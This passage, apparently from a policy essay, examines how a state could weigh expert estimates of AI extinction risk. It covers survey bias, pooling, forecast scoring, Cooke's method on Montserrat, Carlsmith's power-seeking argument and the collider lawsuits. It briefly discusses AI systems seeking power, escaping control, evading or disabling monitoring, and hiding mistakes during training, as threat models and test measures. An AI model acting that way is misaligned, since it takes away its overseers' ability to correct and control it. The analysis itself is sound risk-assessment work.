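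A low response rate leaves room for any of these effects. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If only 15% of the researchers invited responded, the share among all of them could be as low as 6% or as high as 91%, depending on the others' views, though neither extreme is plausible. AI Impacts paid respondents and revealed little about the content beforehand so that views about risk would not affect who took part. The direction of the bias in its survey is unclear, but the upward bias is probably stronger in the specialist panels, where people joined knowing that the subject was danger.

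### How pooling can decide the answer

Suppose a government recruits five experts without bias, and they put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 12%, and the median is 1%. Logarithmic pooling, the method Lohn describes, converts each probability to odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This geometric mean of odds also gives about 1%.

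The choice of method can determine whether a policy is justified. If a life is valued at $1 million and the illustrative halt removes 1% of the risk, the threshold is about 0.6%, and the halt is justified under every method. If the halt also delays medicines and growth worth $5 trillion, the threshold rises to about 7%, and the halt is justified only under the arithmetic mean. The choice also matters for the 2023 survey, whose median of 5% is below the 7% threshold and whose mean of 16.2% is above it.

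The methods also differ in which expert can move the result:

| Method | Original answers | Highest changes from 50% to 90% | Lowest changes from 0.01% to 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one of the experts understands the technology correctly and officials have no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being the correct one, so the overall probability is the average of their estimates. Field's two clusters might be such a case, because people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent hold rival theories.

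The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether officials pool the estimates before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the technology is dangerous, and all five experts accept this, so each should multiply her odds by ten. The geometric method then gives about 9% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 58% if officials pool first and 31% if the experts update first. The geometric method therefore suits a panel that will go on learning together. Its weakness is that a single estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero.

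The median is defensible when officials suspect that some answers are careless or strategic, because exaggerating an extreme answer doesn't change the median. But it also leaves out real information, since the median would still be 1% if the two most worried experts had said 2% instead of 10% and 50%.

Averaging is the wrong way to combine estimates from experts who have independent evidence. Suppose two doctors each start with a 50% estimate that a patient has a disease, run separate tests, and arrive at 70%. Together their results support about 84%, but every method above gives 70%. AI experts read much the same papers, so officials have little reason to raise the pooled figure this way.

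### Who gets a veto

Requiring near-unanimity gives the least worried experts a veto, as does acting on the lowest estimate. At least one in twenty respondents to the 2023 survey answered 0%, so a rule requiring every expert to see some risk would have blocked even a disclosure requirement. Many leading AI experts work for the companies that a restriction would apply to, so the rule would give some of those companies a say over their own regulation.

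Companies can also pay to prolong a dispute. An executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", years after scientists had shown that smoking causes cancer. Anderson's questions about interests and openness to criticism help to identify people hired to spread doubt. They are less useful for assessing a sincere sceptic who works for an AI company and whose objections may be correct.

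A government that wants to restrict a technology can manufacture agreement just as easily. If officials add two people who say 50% to the panel of five, the median rises from 1% to 10%. If they instead add two who say 0.01%, it falls to 0.1%. Officials could also choose the question that produces the higher answer, or count warnings separately when they all rely on one source. Once a legal power depends on the result, experts have a reason to answer strategically, and someone who believes the probability is 20% might say 90% to bring about a halt.

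Rules made in advance can limit this. A legislature could define who counts as an expert, fix the wording of the question and the method for combining answers before anyone responds, and require the panel to publish its members' interests and the full distribution of answers. It could also ask the panel about the specific claim that a measure depends on. A disclosure duty requires agreement that the risk is not negligible and that the information would help, while a halt requires agreement that halting would reduce the risk. To judge whether a halt would do so, the panel would have to include people who study rival governments and how companies respond to bans.

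### Reporting agreement and evidence separately

The IPCC gives less power to dissenters because it treats agreement as only part of the support for a finding. In its 2010 guidance, it asked its authors to grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to grade agreement separately as low, medium or high. The authors combine the two grades into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is greatest when several independent lines of good evidence are consistent and the experts agree on what they show.

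Separate grades for agreement and evidence let readers distinguish a finding that experts accept on thin evidence from one they dispute despite ample evidence. The claim that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe might receive grades of high agreement and limited evidence. An estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 would rate low on both. The claim that a particular model can break into computer networks could receive a grade of robust evidence after repeated tests, even if experts disagreed about how much harm would follow.

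Under the guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they present them. A government could likewise treat extinction from AI as a concern serious enough to justify gathering evidence but not yet supported well enough to justify a ban. Under such a system, an expert can lower the grade for agreement by dissenting alone, but to lower the grade for evidence she has to show what is wrong with the evidence.

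## Forecasting record as the required standard

Experts can agree and be wrong, so a state might also ask whether the forecasters have a record of accuracy. A good record could justify trusting a forecaster who cannot fully explain her estimate. But nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so the state would have to judge forecasters by their forecasts of other events.

### How to score a forecast

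Calibration alone is a poor test. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ruth gives rain a 30% chance every day. Tom says 60% on five days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the other five, which stay dry. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Tom is much more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On a wet day, Ruth's 30% scores 0.49 and Tom's 60% scores 0.16. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if she was certain and right, and becomes more negative the lower the probability she gave.

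| Average over the ten days | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Log score (closer to zero is better) | −0.61 | −0.34 |

Both rules are proper, meaning a forecaster expects her best score from stating what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a forecasting website, describes an improper rule that scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to the correct outcome. Someone who is 80% sure of rain expects a score of 0.68 if she says 80% and 0.8 if she says 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, she expects a penalty of 0.16 if she says 80% and 0.20 if she says 100%.

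The Brier and log scoring rules differ most on rare events. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible on one question. Her log score is minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise her average.

### Can a record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no scoring rule adequately penalizes forecasters who exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor then ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of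 outscoring G.

Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The floor matters only for events whose true probability is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected log score is better by an amount proportional to ε, so his average advantage over all events is proportional to ε². Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N events has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's advantage stands out only if this is much smaller than ε², which requires roughly

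N ≈ 1/ε⁴

or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is proportional to ε³, so N is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. These are only orders of magnitude, and with the constants left in, the log score needs about two billion.

Most of that number comes from assuming that F and G predict different events. If they predict the same events, they get identical scores on every event with a probability above 1%, so the luck on those events cancels out. The number falls further if the organisers ask only about rare events.

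| What F and G predict | Forecasts needed under the log score |
|---|---|
| Different events, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 2 billion |
| The same events, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 100,000 |
| The same events, all with probabilities below 1% | About 1,000 |

A very large exaggeration shows up even sooner. Suppose G assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if G were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. In general, it takes about 3/q events without an occurrence to cast serious doubt on a claimed probability of q, so exposing a false claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events.

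We can detect exaggerated tail risks from a forecaster's record only if the forecaster has answered hundreds or thousands of comparable questions. Nobody can write that many comparable questions for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her election record gives us no reason to believe her. This objection about the reference class is stronger than their calculation, because no change to the scoring would resolve it.

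They also suspect that the log score pushes estimates up, because it penalizes a forecast of zero so heavily. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, even though she thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is far lower. But the average is also the correct input to the threshold formula, so this is not a distortion if the government is weighing costs and benefits.

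Forecasters have replied that people who decline to give a number are still judging how likely something is. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has some probability in mind, but nobody can score its accuracy because the official never stated it.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Rewards for accuracy work badly for forecasts of catastrophe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks a forecaster how likely his firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. She maximizes her expected pay by saying zero, because she will collect nothing if the firm fails. Likewise, a forecaster whose reward depends on the world's survival has no financial reason to predict its end.

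One way round this is to reward people for matching other people's answers. In an early version, two players labelled the same picture and won if their labels agreed. As Lehmann points out, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" because her partner may not know the species, so the game rewards her for leaving out what only she knows.

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reduce this problem. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into separate groups, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The paper acknowledges that everyone could lazily settle on the same easy answer. But if each forecaster knows that somebody in the tournament is working hard, and expects hard work to lead people to the same answer, the best strategy is to work hard too. Using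 obscure information is less risky when teams are large. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an untranslated article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

The researchers tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who each completed ten forecasting tasks. They randomly assigned people to receive no reward for accuracy, a reward based on a proper scoring rule applied to actual outcomes, or a reward for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Those rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' forecasts were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting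 ranking of policies holds up well in hindsight.

The experiment is weaker evidence for extinction forecasts than it seems. Lehmann notes that the method calls for participants to predict each other's answers, but in the experiment they predicted the answers of superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against real outcomes. A tournament on extinction has no such outcomes to score against. The experiment shows that people make an effort when they have to match good forecasters, but it can't show that good forecasters know anything about extinction. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them for policy yet.

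Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method assumes forecasters have no easier way to predict each other than to look for the truth. Once a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters can start from those figures and adjust them slightly. Their estimates would then converge without anyone learning anything.

The same doubt applies to the persuasion tournament, where the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. They may have understood their opponents' arguments better, or they may just have known what most people think, which is what reciprocal scoring rewards.

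### How the tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked questions that could be checked within a few years. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of three tests of AI models and a mathematics competition.

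| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

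The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters' estimates if one uses any. They based that advice on earlier research in which subject experts had done worse.

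Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Good scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that someone can foresee the effects of a new technology.

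People who were more accurate on the short-run questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the long-run risks. A government that picked its advisers by their scores on these questions would therefore have had no reason to expect a more or less worried panel. With only 38 questions, though, a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

### From milestones to catastrophe

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier in recent years. Forecasters should revise their estimates after a surprise, but those who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they could, they should already have made it. When forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the earlier ones were probably biased, and a government should be wary of any estimate of danger that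 relied on them.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity this century, and a 2% chance that it would then cause extinction. Her overall estimate is 0.4%. If rapid progress persuades her to raise the 20% to 80%, her overall estimate rises to 1.6%, crossing the threshold of about 0.6% for the illustrative halt, even though her 2% estimate of the danger from powerful AI has not changed.

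A sceptic's record of predicting AI milestones is evidence about her forecasts of AI capability, but it is almost no evidence about her 2% estimate of the chance that AI will escape control once it is that capable. The same holds for a worried expert who predicted every benchmark correctly. He has earned some trust about how capable AI will be in 2030, but his 25% estimate that it will then escape control is no better tested than her 2%.

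Even the first number is harder to test than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the figure but think it means little, because the question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The persuasion tournament used a less technical test, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

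Forecasters can make the later steps somewhat easier to test by agreeing in advance on what each side expects to see first. If the worried expert thinks models will probably start to evade monitoring in ordinary use within three years, and the sceptic thinks this very unlikely, what happens in that time will count against one of their forecasts. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if they improved only for events up to five years ahead.

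### Cooke's classical method

The best example of tested judgment guiding the use of force comes from volcanology. It relies on a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed at Delft University of Technology. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how the method works.

A facilitator first asks the experts "seed" questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the facilitator does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate and a range that he is 90% sure contains the true value. If he is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below his ranges, 45% between the bottom of the range and the median, 45% between the median and the top, and 5% above.

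An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the expected shares by at least as much as he did. For each of the four intervals, let s be the share of true values that fell into it and p the share that should have. Let N be the number of seed questions. The facilitator adds up s × ln(s/p) over the intervals, multiplies the total by 2N, and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

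An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so he also gets an information score, which is higher when his ranges are narrower. His weight is the product of the two scores. Here is an invented example with 20 seed questions and assumed information scores:

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 1 | 52% |
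| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Cleo | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3 | 0.02% |

Cleo sounds the most precise, but she has almost no influence because half of the true values fell outside her ranges. Calibration usually affects an expert's influence more than precision does, because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

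The facilitator then asks the question that matters and averages the answers using these weights. If Ada puts the chance that an eruption will reach a village at 10%, Ben at 20% and Cleo at 90%, a simple average gives 40% and the weighted average about 15%. In the long run, an expert maximises his expected score only by saying what he believes. The theory also requires a cut-off score below which an expert gets no weight, but it doesn't set the value, so the facilitator has to choose it.

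### The exclusion zones on Montserrat

Volcanologists had seen the harm done in the Caribbean by both underestimating and overestimating the danger of an eruption. In 1902 an eruption on Martinique killed as many as 29,000 people, partly because the authorities had put politics ahead of public fears. In 1976 officials on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, but the feared eruption never came. The scientists there had quarrelled in public, and their advice lost credibility. Aspinall and a colleague then proposed using Cooke's method in the next crisis.

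That crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory, became active for the first time in about 400 years. According to the University of Bristol's *Volcanic Risk Reduction*, it was the first live volcanic emergency in which scientists used a formal procedure of this kind. They wrote the seed questions hurriedly in the first weeks. One was what percentage of volcano deaths worldwide came from pyroclastic flows, the fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that were the main danger on the island. Over the following decade, more than 70 scientists and technicians answered the questions.

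The highest expert weight was initially 48,000 times the lowest. The analysts could reduce this ratio to 27 by treating the seed questions as if there had been only a third as many. Aspinall says that people who rely on such studies often find a narrower spread easier to accept. Analysts therefore still have some discretion even when experts' judgment has been tested.

The scientists used the weighted answers to estimate the probabilities of different eruptions, and computer simulations turned these into a probability for each possible number of deaths. Officials could see how much that risk would fall if they extended the exclusion zone, and how it compared with the risk from hurricanes and earthquakes.

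The government enforced the zones with criminal law. Under regulations from 1996, reprinted in the Government of Montserrat's *Emergency Powers and Related Legislation* (2019), anyone who entered an unsafe area without permission, or refused to leave it, faced a fine of up to $2,000 or six months in prison, and the police could arrest suspects there. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Definition Of Boundary Limits and Volcanic Risk Map for Soufriere Hills Volcano* (1997) records that in September 1997 the exclusion zone was open only for scientific monitoring and national security. The Jamaica Observer (2007) reported that when another collapse threatened about 50 households, the governor warned that the police would prosecute anyone who stayed. Later orders let in permit holders, who had to carry a radio and a working phone.

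*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) compared 110 of these forecasts with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% scored better under the Brier rule than an uninformed guess would have. That is a low bar, but few official predictions of danger have been tested even that far. The volcano killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone in June 1997, and nobody after that in the years the study covered.

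It is harder to show that the probabilities determined the zone boundaries. Aspinall and Wadge admit that few if any boundary changes can be traced directly to a specific piece of the committee's advice, though most were consistent with it. The link is clearer in a case where officials relaxed a restriction. The scientists estimated that people exporting sand from the abandoned capital, Plymouth, would face 8 to 20 times the occupational risk of British mining and quarrying workers, and the government then allowed the exports under controls.

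### What AI would need to copy Montserrat

Good seed questions would be the hardest thing to supply. Questions about published benchmarks would reward experts who had already seen the results. Better questions would use developers' results that the experts have not seen, such as how often a new model tried to disable its monitoring in a company's internal tests, or how many hours outside testers needed to get past its safeguards. Compulsory disclosure to a regulator would provide such results regularly, which is a further reason to begin with it.

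The questions that matter would also have to resemble the seed questions. On Montserrat, the scientists usually forecast about a year ahead and could draw on the behaviour of similar volcanoes elsewhere. They had the most trouble with eruptions far larger than any in the island's record. A panel on AI could likewise estimate the chance that criminals will use a particular model to shut down a hospital within a year, or that a company will lose control of an agent on its own network. Its members would build up a record on these questions, but good scores would not give them special authority on extinction by 2100, because that question is very different from the seed questions.

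Within those limits, Cooke's method would remove some of the weaknesses of a panel that relies on agreement. Officials would gain little by packing the panel with alarmists if the newcomers did badly on the seed questions, and a company's experts could not block a finding just by dissenting. A facilitator from outside the government and the industry would have to write the questions and fix the cut-off before seeing any answers. The experts should answer in confidence, as they did on Montserrat, where Aspinall found that this encouraged people to say what they thought. Confidentiality would matter at least as much to an engineer whose employer might lose a product.

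Montserrat never settled how high a risk had to be before the state could act on it, and Aspinall and Wadge note that neither the island nor anywhere else had criteria for a tolerable level of volcanic risk. A law on AI could, for example, let a regulator delay a release when the panel's weighted probability of a defined harm within twelve months passes a stated threshold. The delay could lapse at the next assessment unless the panel renewed its finding. On Montserrat the scientists usually met every six months and treated each assessment as out of date as soon as the volcano did something significant.

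## A causal argument as the required standard

Nobody can build a forecasting record on human extinction, but an expert can still give a causal argument, which is a step-by-step account of how she thinks the harm would come about. A developer can do little with a bare estimate of 10% except disagree, but he can test the claim that models trained in a certain way will learn to hide their mistakes by training one and checking whether it does. The probabilities given to each step are still credences, but both sides can see which step they disagree about.

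### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and assigns each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have come true. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking.

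| Step | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
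| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The method gave Carlsmith an unstable number. His low and high guesses for the steps produced totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement. Carlsmith thinks safe systems may be much harder to build because developers select systems for measurable behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the goals behind it. A sceptic who puts that step at 5% and accepts every other figure gets a total of 0.64%. This is almost exactly the threshold for the illustrative halt, although that calculation assumed that everyone dies, and people could survive a catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense. Carlsmith and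 the sceptic can then argue about how well training controls a system's goals, which researchers can study. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines evidence for closely related claims, including that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps came true. Suppose an argument has three steps that all depend on whether AI systems' goals are hard to control. If they are, each step independently has a 90% chance of coming true, and if they are not, each has a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely will put each step at 50%, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because each step that comes true makes the others more likely. Carlsmith uses conditional probabilities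 to avoid this mistake, but warns that people may struggle to imagine how much seeing the earlier steps come true would change their minds.

Ignoring dependence can also make the estimate too high. If a trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments into shutting the systems down, an estimate that leaves out that reaction will overstate the chance of a permanent loss of power.

The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%, so an author can lower a risk estimate by splitting the argument into more steps. Splitting can also make a technology look dangerous, since five necessary safeguards that each have a 90% chance of working give a 59% chance of safety. Carlsmith restated his argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but he admits he was already used to his original figures.

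A chain also covers only one route to the harm, so Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI if his credences are right. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves. If another, independent route also had a 5% chance, the total would be almost 10%.

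There may be routes to harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate each scenario's probability and losses. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb scattering radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Separating the two jobs makes sense because added detail can make an outcome seem more likely, as it probably did in the AI Impacts survey.

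### From mechanism to a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue for a worldwide ban without relying on a precise probability. They say that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so nobody chooses the goals a system ends up with, and those goals will differ from the ones its makers wanted. If such a system were far more capable than people, it would pursue its goals using resources that people need to live. Nobody would survive, so developers could not learn from their mistake.

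Yudkowsky and Soares think an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. We can't predict where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will go, but we know the ice will melt. If many paths lead to extinction, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one path understates the total risk, so it is fair to criticize using a chain like Carlsmith's to estimate that total. But physicists have extensively tested the laws behind the ice prediction, and nobody has a comparably tested law about the goals that AI training produces.

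An argument for near-certain disaster does not need a precise number, because 50% and 99% would both justify the illustrative halt many times over. But a reader who finds one of its steps only somewhat plausible still has to decide how plausible it is, and a government that imposes the halt acts as if the probability exceeds the threshold.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want governments first to build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI work, and later to halt that work until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume safely. A government could justify building the switch with weaker evidence than it would need for a halt, although the switch would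 involve monitoring developers' computers, which would itself be coercive.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A careful argument can still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the risk the argument computes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A government needs

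P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the reported figure.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know that lives are at stake. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and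 the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The correction matters much less for larger estimates. If there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's argument is flawed, and the risk is 0.1% if it is, his 5% estimate falls to about 2.6%, which still exceeds the threshold for a halt. The correction matters more for a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million. Unless she is almost certain of her argument, most of the risk comes from the chance that she is wrong.

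Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not condemn every activity, even though no proof of safety is certain. In their example, dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A causal argument is therefore useful even when nobody trusts its numbers. Critics give a reason to worry about errors in the safety case if they can describe a plausible mechanism for harm, but not otherwise.

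### The collider's changing safety case

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator near Geneva, described a way it could cause a catastrophe. They feared its collisions could create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. CERN, the European physics laboratory, first started the machine in 2008.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how physicists' reassurances changed. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black hole would quickly evaporate, through a process that nobody had observed. After a pioneer of the theory behind this process questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned a new analysis. The resulting 2008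 paper argued that black holes either would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.

Johnson suspects that the physicists had decided on their conclusion in advance. All five members of the 2008 safety group worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". But honest scientists also change their arguments when critics find a weakness. Ord and colleagues think the 2008 paper's three lines of defence are significantly stronger together than separately, although each has weaknesses. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

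They still did not think the paper settled the matter. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, as happened with an earlier American collider. One analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the machine had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed its destruction. The researchers' correction lowered the limit to one in a trillion per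 year.

### Why the lawsuits failed

Opponents of the Geneva collider sued in several countries, and most of the cases ended before a judge weighed the physics. *The Black Hole Case* records that a Swiss action failed because a treaty gives CERN immunity. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the European Court of Human Rights refused to block the start-up in a brief email that gave no reasons.

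Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US agencies that had helped fund the project, demanding a study of its environmental effects. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit because the American role was too small for the environmental law to apply. She accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned more than just physicists.

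Wagner lost his appeal to the Ninth Circuit in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that speculative fear of future harm is not an injury that entitles someone to sue. They also noted, according to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, that the United States did not control CERN, so the US government's failure to write an environmental report could not cause the Earth's destruction. The rule about speculative fear makes it hard for anyone who warns of extinction to sue, because the injury stays speculative until it is too late. But the court also said that a "credible threat" can be enough, and a good causal argument is one way to show that a threat is credible.

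German courts came closer to ruling on the merits. The BVerfG (2010), Germany's constitutional court, rejected a woman's complaint as insufficiently substantiated. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), it found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". That is close to requiring a causal argument. According to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012), a court in Münster later found no reason to doubt CERN's safety reports. That court did address the evidence, but it relied on the organisation that wanted to run the experiment.

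### How a judge could assess a claim she cannot check

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thinks courts should hear such cases. Courts have sometimes stopped dangerous work before anyone was hurt. In 1946 a US appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal mine from weakening the mountainside above its track. The judges accepted that a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that standard would forbid almost all activities, including running a railway, because they carry some risk of death.

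*The Black Hole Case* offers a judge four lines of inquiry that do not require her to follow the physics:

- whether the underlying theory is new or changing fast
- whether the work is complex enough to hide mistakes
- whether groupthink could have led honest people to miss a danger
- whether the assessors stand to gain from a particular answer

Investigators of the Columbia space shuttle disaster reasoned similarly, blaming NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the craft. Johnson later suggested comparing scientists' confidence in their own experiments with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent", but warned that experts in finance can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

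Johnson's questions help a judge estimate P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed, but not P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if it is. A close-knit group with a stake in the answer can still be right. A judge who asked only these questions could stop almost any experiment in a poorly understood field, so she should first require the challenger to describe a mechanism for the disaster that the published objections don't rule out.

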